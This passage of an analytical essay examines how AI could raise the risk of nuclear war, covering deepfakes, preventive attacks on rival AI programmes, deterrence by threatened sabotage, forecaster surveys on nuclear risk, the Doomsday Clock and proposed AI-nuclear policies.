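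A government that wanted to flood a rival with false reports could hire people to write them, so AI mainly makes the work cheaper and faster. AI makes a bigger difference for audio and video, because software can now use recorded speeches to imitate a general's voice well enough to fool the general's colleagues, which few people can do. But leaders of nuclear states can check what they see online against other sources. Satellite and radar data would contradict a fake video of a missile launch, just as they contradicted the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

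Sensors are much less useful for judging intentions. Radar cannot show whether a recorded order to prepare an attack is real, or whether a rival's offer to withdraw is sincere. Once fakes are common, a leader may also dismiss a genuine message. If a president broadcast an offer to stop fighting and the enemy took it for a forgery, the war could continue even though both sides wanted to end it.

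## Fear of a permanent AI lead and preventive attack

A state might attack a rival's AI programme because it expects the rival to gain a permanent lead. This would be a preventive attack, which tries to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than a pre-emptive one against a strike that seems imminent. The danger depends on what leaders expect of AI, and so far few seem to expect a permanent lead. Governments have also repeatedly considered preventive attacks on major rivals' nuclear programmes and decided against them, which is fairly reassuring.

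### The logic of preventive war

Suppose a state and its rival both want something lasting, such as control of a region, which is worth 100 to the state. The state would have a 50% chance of winning it by force today, but the rival is growing stronger and the chance will soon fall to 10%. The value of the state's position will then drop by 40, from 50 to 10. If a war now would do the state damage equal to 20, fighting looks worthwhile.

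A 10% risk of nuclear retaliation costing 1,000 reverses the answer, because it adds 100 to the expected cost of the war. Attacking makes sense only if

(p₁ − p₂)V > c + qR

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of winning now and later, V is the value of the stake, c is the cost of the war, q is the chance of retaliation and R is its cost. With these numbers, any risk of retaliation above 2% is enough to make waiting better.

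This is a simplification. No leader could estimate these things reliably, a declining state that waits could catch up or find allies, and waiting also carries a risk of nuclear war.

Both states would usually gain from a deal, since war destroys things they value. The rising state could promise its rival a fair share permanently, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. AI could make it harder to solve, because a country with an overwhelming lead could ignore the international pressure that normally makes states keep their word. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would restrict itself that much.

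### Why an AI lead might look permanent

The fear is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some people in the AI industry think that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that such statements give China and Russia good reason to worry.

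The belief that the AI race is winner-takes-all raises the stake in the earlier calculation. If a government thinks losing the race would be as bad as suffering nuclear retaliation, the stake rises from 100 to 1,000, and the government would accept a much larger risk.

| What the declining state believes | Gain from attacking, before any retaliation | Risk of retaliation that cancels the gain |
|---|---:|---:|
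| The stake is worth 100 | 20 | 2% |
| The stake is worth 1,000 | 380 | 38% |
| The stake is worth 1,000, but an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the rival | 180 | 18% |
| The stake is worth 1,000, but there is only a 10% chance that the rival's lead would be decisive | 20 | 2% |
| The stake is worth 1,000, and both doubts apply | 0 | 0% |

A government that is sure of the danger might therefore accept a one in three chance of nuclear retaliation, while one with ordinary doubts would not attack.

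Self-improving systems are the main reason to expect a small lead to grow. AI already does much of the programming in AI research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this may be an early stage of a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The paper quotes a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

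The speed of the acceleration also affects whether anyone could respond. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and react if it took months or years. China might not notice a faster acceleration in time, and the United States might never gain a decisive lead from a slower one.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would last. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that dominance may require a large gap. For example, a country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The follower could keep the gap small by training its own model on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined and well-funded state.

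Even a state with a large AI lead would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat the likely methods of disarming a nuclear state, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney adds that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an imperfect attack could leave dozens of warheads. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but not evidence that a nuclear state can be disarmed. A government that trusts its nuclear weapons to survive an attack has much less reason to strike a rival's data centres.

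Governments also can't easily tell who is ahead, so one could wrongly conclude that its rival was close to a breakthrough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes the most advanced AI yet is being trained there, perhaps after the rival has started hiding its work. But this uncertainty could also deter an attack, since the government would be starting a war without knowing whether the threat was real or which building to hit.

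### Whether racing invites an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, rivals that understand this have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
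- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, because rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves. The race would then be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American work on AI, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if China can't, China has more reason to attack.

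To test the argument for racing, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive, so they do not show that a war is likely. They also have to explain why a rival would risk nuclear retaliation, and they suggest that it might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. As evidence they cite a wargame in which lagging states regularly fought the leading one. But the game was about transformative AI, so its players had probably accepted a premise that real leaders might dismiss.

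Much of the disagreement about racing concerns what each side would gain by it. A RAND study found that competition between the United States and China could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

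| Payoff to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Their own view | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the payoffs Katzke and Futerman assign, a state should hold back from racing if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they think a state would gain little by racing alone. If the payoff for racing alone were 8 instead of 2, the threshold would be 33%.

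Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on their numbers, but this is only just true. A state does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival would favour racing. Their better argument is that a state's choice affects what its rival does, because racing may persuade a hesitant rival to race as well.

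Rendall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They warn that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Rendall's two co-authors are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the two papers are not independent support for each other.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the same fear could keep the peace. If every major power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, none should try. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

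The sabotage would begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that failed, a state could move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Delaney adds killing AI researchers, striking data centres with small nuclear weapons, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics across much of the country, but thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme options. Nuclear war could start directly with one of these nuclear strikes, or with American retaliation for a conventional attack.

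Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each, conditional on the ones before it.

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

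Multiplying these three estimates, which are all one researcher's guesses, gives about a 25% chance that the threat works. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That is the dangerous outcome, but it need not mean war, because the United States might simply move its AI work to underground data centres.

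Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing is still concentrated in a few places, which makes it fairly easy to sabotage. Both could be right for a while, since a few successful attacks might delay the programme without destroying it.

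Mazarr also objects that there is no obvious moment to attack, because a country can expand its data centres gradually without ever crossing a clear line, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. A state could also signal its limits by starting with minor sabotage. The comparison with aircraft is only partly reassuring, because both sides can see an aircraft cross a border but may disagree about what an AI model can do.

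The most serious objection is that constant readiness to attack could cause a war. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other's research for signs of danger and may misread them. Better computer security could make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a state could stop one only with missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours this form of deterrence should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies and build data centres far from cities and military bases. But weaker security would make it easier for criminals and hostile states to steal the models.

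Deterrence might also not last. As software and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres to reach a given level of AI, so a rival will have fewer obvious targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study because it could help gain time, but they cannot say whether it or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each spread out and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly favours making AI systems resilient over trying to win the AI race or slow it. A country that expects to survive its rival's progress has less reason to start a war to stop it.

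### What states did about rivals' bombs

The closest historical test is how governments reacted when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons. The United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Some American officials and generals called for a preventive war. NSC-68, a 1950 policy review, rejected the idea, partly because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. Eisenhower's administration rejected it again in 1954.

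China came closer to being attacked. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy find out whether the Soviet Union might help to stop the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. After border clashes in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

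The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 is especially reassuring because other drawbacks were enough to prevent an attack even though China had no means of nuclear retaliation. But American officials also expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the balance of power, whereas a government that believed a rival could gain a permanent AI lead would expect to lose far more.

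States have attacked the nuclear programmes of countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both nuclear-armed, so these cases are more relevant to an AI programme in a country without nuclear weapons.

Iran's nuclear programme was also a target of sabotage. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. No war followed, but Iran soon replaced the centrifuges, and the bombing came 15 years later. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a programme without starting a war, but it may not remove the pressure for a physical attack.

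Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, because the United States risked nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power. They think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban crisis, however, Kennedy rejected an air strike and settled the dispute with a deal.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This may be because a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do and have more power to use against a rival.

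An AI race could also make a war that began for another reason more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Such a war seems a more plausible path to nuclear escalation than a surprise attack in peacetime, because the attacker would already have decided to fight a nuclear-armed rival.

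### Company investment and government statements

Military budgets matter less for this route to nuclear war than for the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. The Pentagon's proposed drones would not give the United States a permanent lead over China, but a civilian company's next model might appear to do so. If Congress cancelled every military AI programme, private companies would keep developing AI and most of the fear of a permanent lead would remain.

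Nearly all of this danger is specific to AI. It would mostly disappear if AI were replaced with something else of equal military value, such as a new fleet of ships, because no one expects a fleet to give its owner lasting control over every other country. But only part of the danger comes from military AI. Military spending adds to it when it makes a civilian project look like a weapons programme. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors already work with leading AI companies to adapt their models for military use. American forces also used Claude in the war with Iran. A rival may therefore see little difference between a company's research and its government's plans.

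Company control could also make it harder to reassure a rival, because a government's promise not to build a superintelligence itself offers little assurance if companies on its territory are free to build one. But an attack on a data centre that mostly serves ordinary customers would be difficult to justify. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

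American officials have often talked about AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 the *New York Times* quoted President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration has also allowed some advanced chips to go to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest.

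According to Rendall and colleagues, China's public statements do not suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Secret Chinese assessments could show more alarm. Still, Axios reported in September 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence.

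Convincing policymakers that AI will change the world could increase or reduce the danger. The newsletter Import AI asks whether doing so is wise, given that a preventive attack becomes more likely if they believe it. Leaders who take superintelligence seriously may be more willing to agree on limits, but they would also have more reason to attack a rival that seemed about to build it.

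## How AI compares with other causes of nuclear war

Nearly all the other main sources of nuclear danger in 2026 would exist without AI, but AI mostly makes them worse. Forecasters think a war between nuclear states would raise the risk of catastrophe far more than technical changes that AI might bring, such as easier tracking of submarines. But no published forecast or survey appears to isolate AI's share of the risk.

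### Dangers that would exist without AI

*Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025) lists five ways in which a nuclear arms race could end in nuclear use, none of which requires AI. An inconclusive conventional war might escalate, or a state might launch a limited nuclear strike to end such a war. A build-up might provoke a rival into attacking, or a state might attack before its rival overtakes it. Nuclear use could also result from an accident or miscalculation.

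New START limited American and Russian warheads, capped each country's deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both countries promised to keep to the limits. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 removed the legal limits and any prospect of resuming inspections. Each side now has to guess more about the other's forces, though the expiry gives neither a new reason to attack. Perry World House blames the lack of a successor treaty mainly on the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up, not on AI.

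China's nuclear build-up makes a new treaty harder to negotiate because three countries now want to feel secure against one another. Caughley notes that the United States might want to match the Chinese and Russian arsenals combined, while China and Russia might each insist on matching the American one. No warhead numbers above zero would satisfy all three demands. If China and Russia each had 1,500 warheads, the United States would want 3,000, and then the other two would want 3,000 each. Most of China's build-up would probably have happened without AI. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time. Perry World House says the test highlighted the uncertainty about China's motives.

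France's increase is much smaller. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to help protect other European countries. France had about 290 warheads, out of roughly 12,000 in the world, so even a large percentage increase would add few weapons. The more important effect may be that Russia would have to consider another country's nuclear decisions in a crisis in eastern Europe. France is responding to Russia and to doubts about American protection, so it would have the same reasons without AI.

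North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and shows no interest in slowing its missile programme. AI-aided tracking could add to its fear of losing its small arsenal, but American aircraft and missiles would threaten the arsenal even without AI.

Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine come from a war it might lose. Three days after Russia invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on special alert, and Russian officials have since hinted at nuclear use to discourage Western help for Ukraine. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence had estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson in late 2022. AI-enabled drones have since helped Ukraine strike deeper into Russia, but the most serious threats came before these drones were common.

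India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and each new crisis could escalate to nuclear war. Caughley cites the view that a nuclear build-up is most dangerous in its early stages, before the rivals have learned to manage crises. If so, the danger should have eased since India and Pakistan's nuclear tests, but the two countries fought again in 2025, 27 years after those tests.

Launch-ready forces and a leader's sole authority to launch are also older than modern AI. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 warheads were on missiles at high alert, nearly all American or Russian. Forces this ready leave little time to catch a false alarm, and sole authority means nobody can legally overrule a president who is mistaken or irrational. Bad information from AI could make both more dangerous.

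The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) argues that discussion of new technology has focused too narrowly on AI in nuclear command, and that the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions is arguably more worrying. This entanglement is older than AI, though faster conventional strikes could make it more dangerous.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared the dangers of military AI with and without nuclear weapons, counting an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near term, because of their cost and limits on production. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. Most of military AI's potential to kill on that scale therefore seems to depend on the nuclear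 weapons that states already have.

### Estimates of the chance of nuclear war

A fault tree starts with an outcome and works backwards through the failures needed to produce it. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used one to study inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville later developed a broader model with 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start.

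A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose warning systems produce two serious false alarms a year, officers fail to resolve 2% of them in time, and a leader who faces an unresolved alarm launches 1% of the time. The yearly risk is then

2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

Researchers can count false alarms when governments release the records. They have much less evidence for the other two numbers, since no leader has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. If each of those two numbers could be five times higher or lower, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 0.0016% to 1%. The model is still useful for identifying what AI would change, namely the number of false alarms and how readily people believe them.

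The alternative is to ask people for their best estimates. The largest survey of nuclear experts to do this is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Participants typically spent about nine hours on two surveys. A sample of 401 members of the American public answered a shorter version.

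The median expert said 5%, with the middle half of experts between 1% and 18.5%. The median superforecaster said 1%, with the middle half between 0.15% and 2.3%. Those who gave higher estimates often mentioned conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave lower estimates pointed to the long record of deterrence and argued that killing 10 million people would probably take a large exchange aimed at cities.

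Earlier surveys asked about different events, so the yearly figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Survey | Participants | Event | Median estimate | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Project for Study of the 21st Century, 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
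| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Same tournament | 88 superforecasters | Same event | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Same study | 41 superforecasters | Same event | 1% | 0.05% |
| Same study | 401 members of the public | Same event | 10% | 0.5% |

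The 2005 group gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, since it implied an 80% chance of no attack.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast several kinds of catastrophe and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 5%, though accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over 20.

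Estimates for a particular crisis can vary far more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Carnegie then held three workshops with forecasters and nuclear experts and again found extraordinary uncertainty about how crises would escalate.

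Also in 2022, 13 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35%, according to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. They thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely cause. If so, AI in early-warning systems could greatly raise or lower the risk. But the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed gave similar chances of an inadvertent (1.3%) and a deliberate (1%) nuclear detonation by 2030.

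### Which events worry forecasters most

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how likely certain events were by 2030, and how much each would change their estimates of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The answers allow a rough comparison between the risk from wars and the risk from changes that AI might help bring about.

If an event has probability p and would multiply the estimated risk by r, the risk if the event does not happen is (1 − pr)/(1 − p) times the present estimate. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would multiply the risk by 2.3. Without an invasion, the risk would be (1 − 0.575)/0.75, or 57%, of the present estimate, which is 43% lower.

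| Event by 2030 | Experts' estimate of its probability | Risk if it happens, as a multiple of the present estimate | Fall in risk if it does not happen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 43% |
| Russia fights a NATO country other than the United States | 10% | 3.0 | 22% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Nuclear and conventional systems become more entangled | 60% | 1.1 | 15% |
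| Russia fights the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 11% |
| India fights Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 10% |
| The world has more than 15,000 nuclear warheads | 35% | 1.1 | 5% |
| Missile submarines become easier to detect | 25% | 1.1 | 3% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it combines medians from people who often disagreed. The entanglement figure is especially uncertain because its multiple of 1.1 could be rounded from anything between 1.05 and 1.15, which would put the fall anywhere from 8% to 22%.

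Entanglement and submarine detection are the rows most closely related to AI, though both could happen without it. The median superforecaster thought neither would change the risk. Both groups were much more worried about wars, which is consistent with AI mattering mainly once a crisis has begun.

These answers also mix causes with warning signs. An invasion of Taiwan would itself raise the risk of nuclear war, but it would also show that relations between China and the United States had collapsed. Participants could raise their estimates for both reasons.

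### What forecasters expect from policies

Williams and colleagues avoided some of this problem in their questions about policies by telling participants to count only the effects of the policy itself. All participants considered the same six policies.

| Policy | Reduction in risk, median expert | Reduction, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption, median expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
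| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of how its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| An end to the American president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| A treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | |

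Under the AI limits, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and then suspend the uses they judged too dangerous. Experts thought this would help about as much as the safety reviews, and 78% expected it to reduce the risk at least somewhat. A 20% cut would lower an estimated risk of 5% by one percentage point. The median reduction in the experts' own estimates was half a percentage point, because many experts started from a lower risk.

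AI's share of the danger could be higher or lower than the 20% figure. It could be higher because the policy leaves out AI in conventional forces, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, and any use of AI in nuclear command that the other five did not consider high-risk. It could be lower because some participants, despite the instructions, gave the policy credit for the cooperation needed to agree on it. Others expected no effect because they doubted that governments wanted AI in nuclear command at all. The median participant in each group thought that a simple statement by nuclear states promising human control of launches would not change the risk.

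Participants expected traditional diplomacy to reduce the risk about as much as limits on AI, although few people answered these questions. The median estimate among 25 experts was that a successor to New START would reduce the risk by 20%. Among ten experts who answered questions about the United States and China, the median estimate for regular high-level talks on nuclear weapons was 25%. Participants disagreed more about ending the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Most thought it would help, but 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, for example by slowing the American response in a crisis or weakening deterrence.

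The study had few participants from Russia, China or the Koreas, and it was available only in English. It ended in August 2024, before the expiry of New START, the recent wars involving India, Pakistan and Iran, and two years of rapid progress in AI. Participants today might give more weight to AI in particular or to all causes of nuclear war.

Newer surveys do not estimate how much of the risk of nuclear war comes from AI either. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national-security specialists, 96% of respondents said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously. These are opinions about what governments should do, not estimates of the chance of war. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), an earlier project by the institute and Metaculus, also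 does not estimate AI's share of the risk. Its forecasters judged whether particular confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, would succeed.

### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Even a perfect forecaster would struggle to say what share of the risk of nuclear war comes from AI, because AI often multiplies an existing danger. The following invented figures show the chance of nuclear war between two countries over ten years.

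| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without military AI | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| With military AI | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Suppose the countries have both military AI and a crisis, so the risk of nuclear war is 3%. Removing the AI would cut it to 1%, so AI seems responsible for 67% of the risk. Ending the crisis would cut it to 0.2%, so the crisis seems responsible for 93%. The shares add up to 160% because most of the possible wars need both causes, so removing either would prevent them.

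The amount of risk AI adds also depends on whether it comes before or after the crisis. If AI comes first, it adds 0.1 percentage points. If the crisis comes first, AI adds two percentage points. Averaging the two orders attributes 35% of the total risk to AI, 62% to the crisis and 3% to other causes. AI's 35% share understates the effect of the countries giving up AI during the crisis, which would cut the risk by 67%.

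Not all of that 67% is specific to AI. If the countries spent the same money on other weapons of equal military value, the risk in the crisis might be 2.2% instead of 3%. Choosing AI would then account for only 0.8 percentage points, or 27% of the total risk, and arms racing in general would account for the rest of the increase.

The experts' answers show the same overlap. The falls in risk in the table of events add up to about 126%, even though the table leaves out many possible causes of nuclear war. The reductions experts expected from each of the six policies add up to 94%, but they expected only 50% from all six together, presumably because different policies would sometimes prevent the same war. Superforecasters saw little overlap between the policies. Their separate estimates add up to 43%, and their estimate for all six together was 42%.

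AI and crises can also cause each other. A government that fears a rival's lead in AI may start a confrontation over the chips needed to build AI, and a government in a crisis may rush AI into service. In the first case, slower AI competition would make a crisis less likely as well as less dangerous. The invented example leaves out this effect because its crisis happens independently of AI.

### AI and the Doomsday Clock

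On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Clock has represented the danger of global catastrophe since 1947. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons for the change. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) adds the possible misuse of biotechnology.

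It was reasonable for the Bulletin to include AI when it set the Doomsday Clock, but the setting is a judgment rather than a measurement. The Bulletin has published no formula for turning dangers into seconds, so nobody can say how many of the four seconds came from AI. The move from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, a 4.5% reduction, does not mean that the risk of catastrophe rose by 4.5%.

The Clock also covers threats other than nuclear war. The nuclear section of the Bulletin's 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, emphasises military operations in three regions during 2025 under the shadow of nuclear weapons. A separate section on disruptive technologies discusses AI, starting with the growth in investment and doubts about the accuracy of language models. Some of the concern about AI is therefore about harms unrelated to nuclear weapons.

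The Clock can miss short crises because the Bulletin usually sets it once a year. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Bulletin moved it back to 12 minutes the next year. The Bulletin set the Clock for 2026 a month before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Williams and colleagues say the Clock relies on about 20 experts, compared with 151 participants in their own study. The larger number helps, but the main advantage of their study is that participants gave probabilities for defined events. In 2030, researchers will be able to check whether China invaded Taiwan and whether the forecasters had given sensible odds, but they won't be able to check in the same way whether the Clock should have stood at 85 seconds or 89.

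## What AI policies would change, and whether anyone could measure it

Governments have so far agreed mostly to limits on AI that require them to give up little. Stricter limits, such as a ban on using AI to track missile launchers, would remove more of the danger but be very hard to verify. Nuclear wars are too rare for researchers to judge any of these policies by counting them, but researchers could measure some of the steps that might lead to one, such as false alarms and officers' mistakes.

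### The main proposals

| Measure | What it binds | Danger it addresses | Could a rival check it? | Would states do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of launch | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI ordering a launch | No | Mostly yes |
| Fail-safe reviews | Each state's checks on its own nuclear systems | False warnings and unauthorised launches | Only that a review took place | In part |
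| Incident channel or agreement | What governments do after an accident involving AI | One side mistaking an accident for an attack | Yes | Sometimes |
| Testing standards | Software that armed forces want to use | Errors in warning, targeting and advice | Only if states share results | In part |
| Spending limits | Military AI budgets | Most of the routes, weakly | No | No |
| Limits on tracking nuclear forces | Sensors and software that search for launchers and submarines | A disarming first strike | Some sensors, but not software | No |

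*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) found no framework designed for AI in nuclear weapons. Existing efforts focused on human control of nuclear decisions. The paper recommended that states also set clear limits on which kinds of AI may be used in nuclear systems.

### Human control of launch

The United States, Britain and France agreed in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear launches. An American official later invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. China had little to gain from a joint pledge, as The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) points out, because the United States had already made the promise on its own. Presidents Biden and Xi still affirmed human control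 over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru in November 2024, but Russia has made no such pledge.

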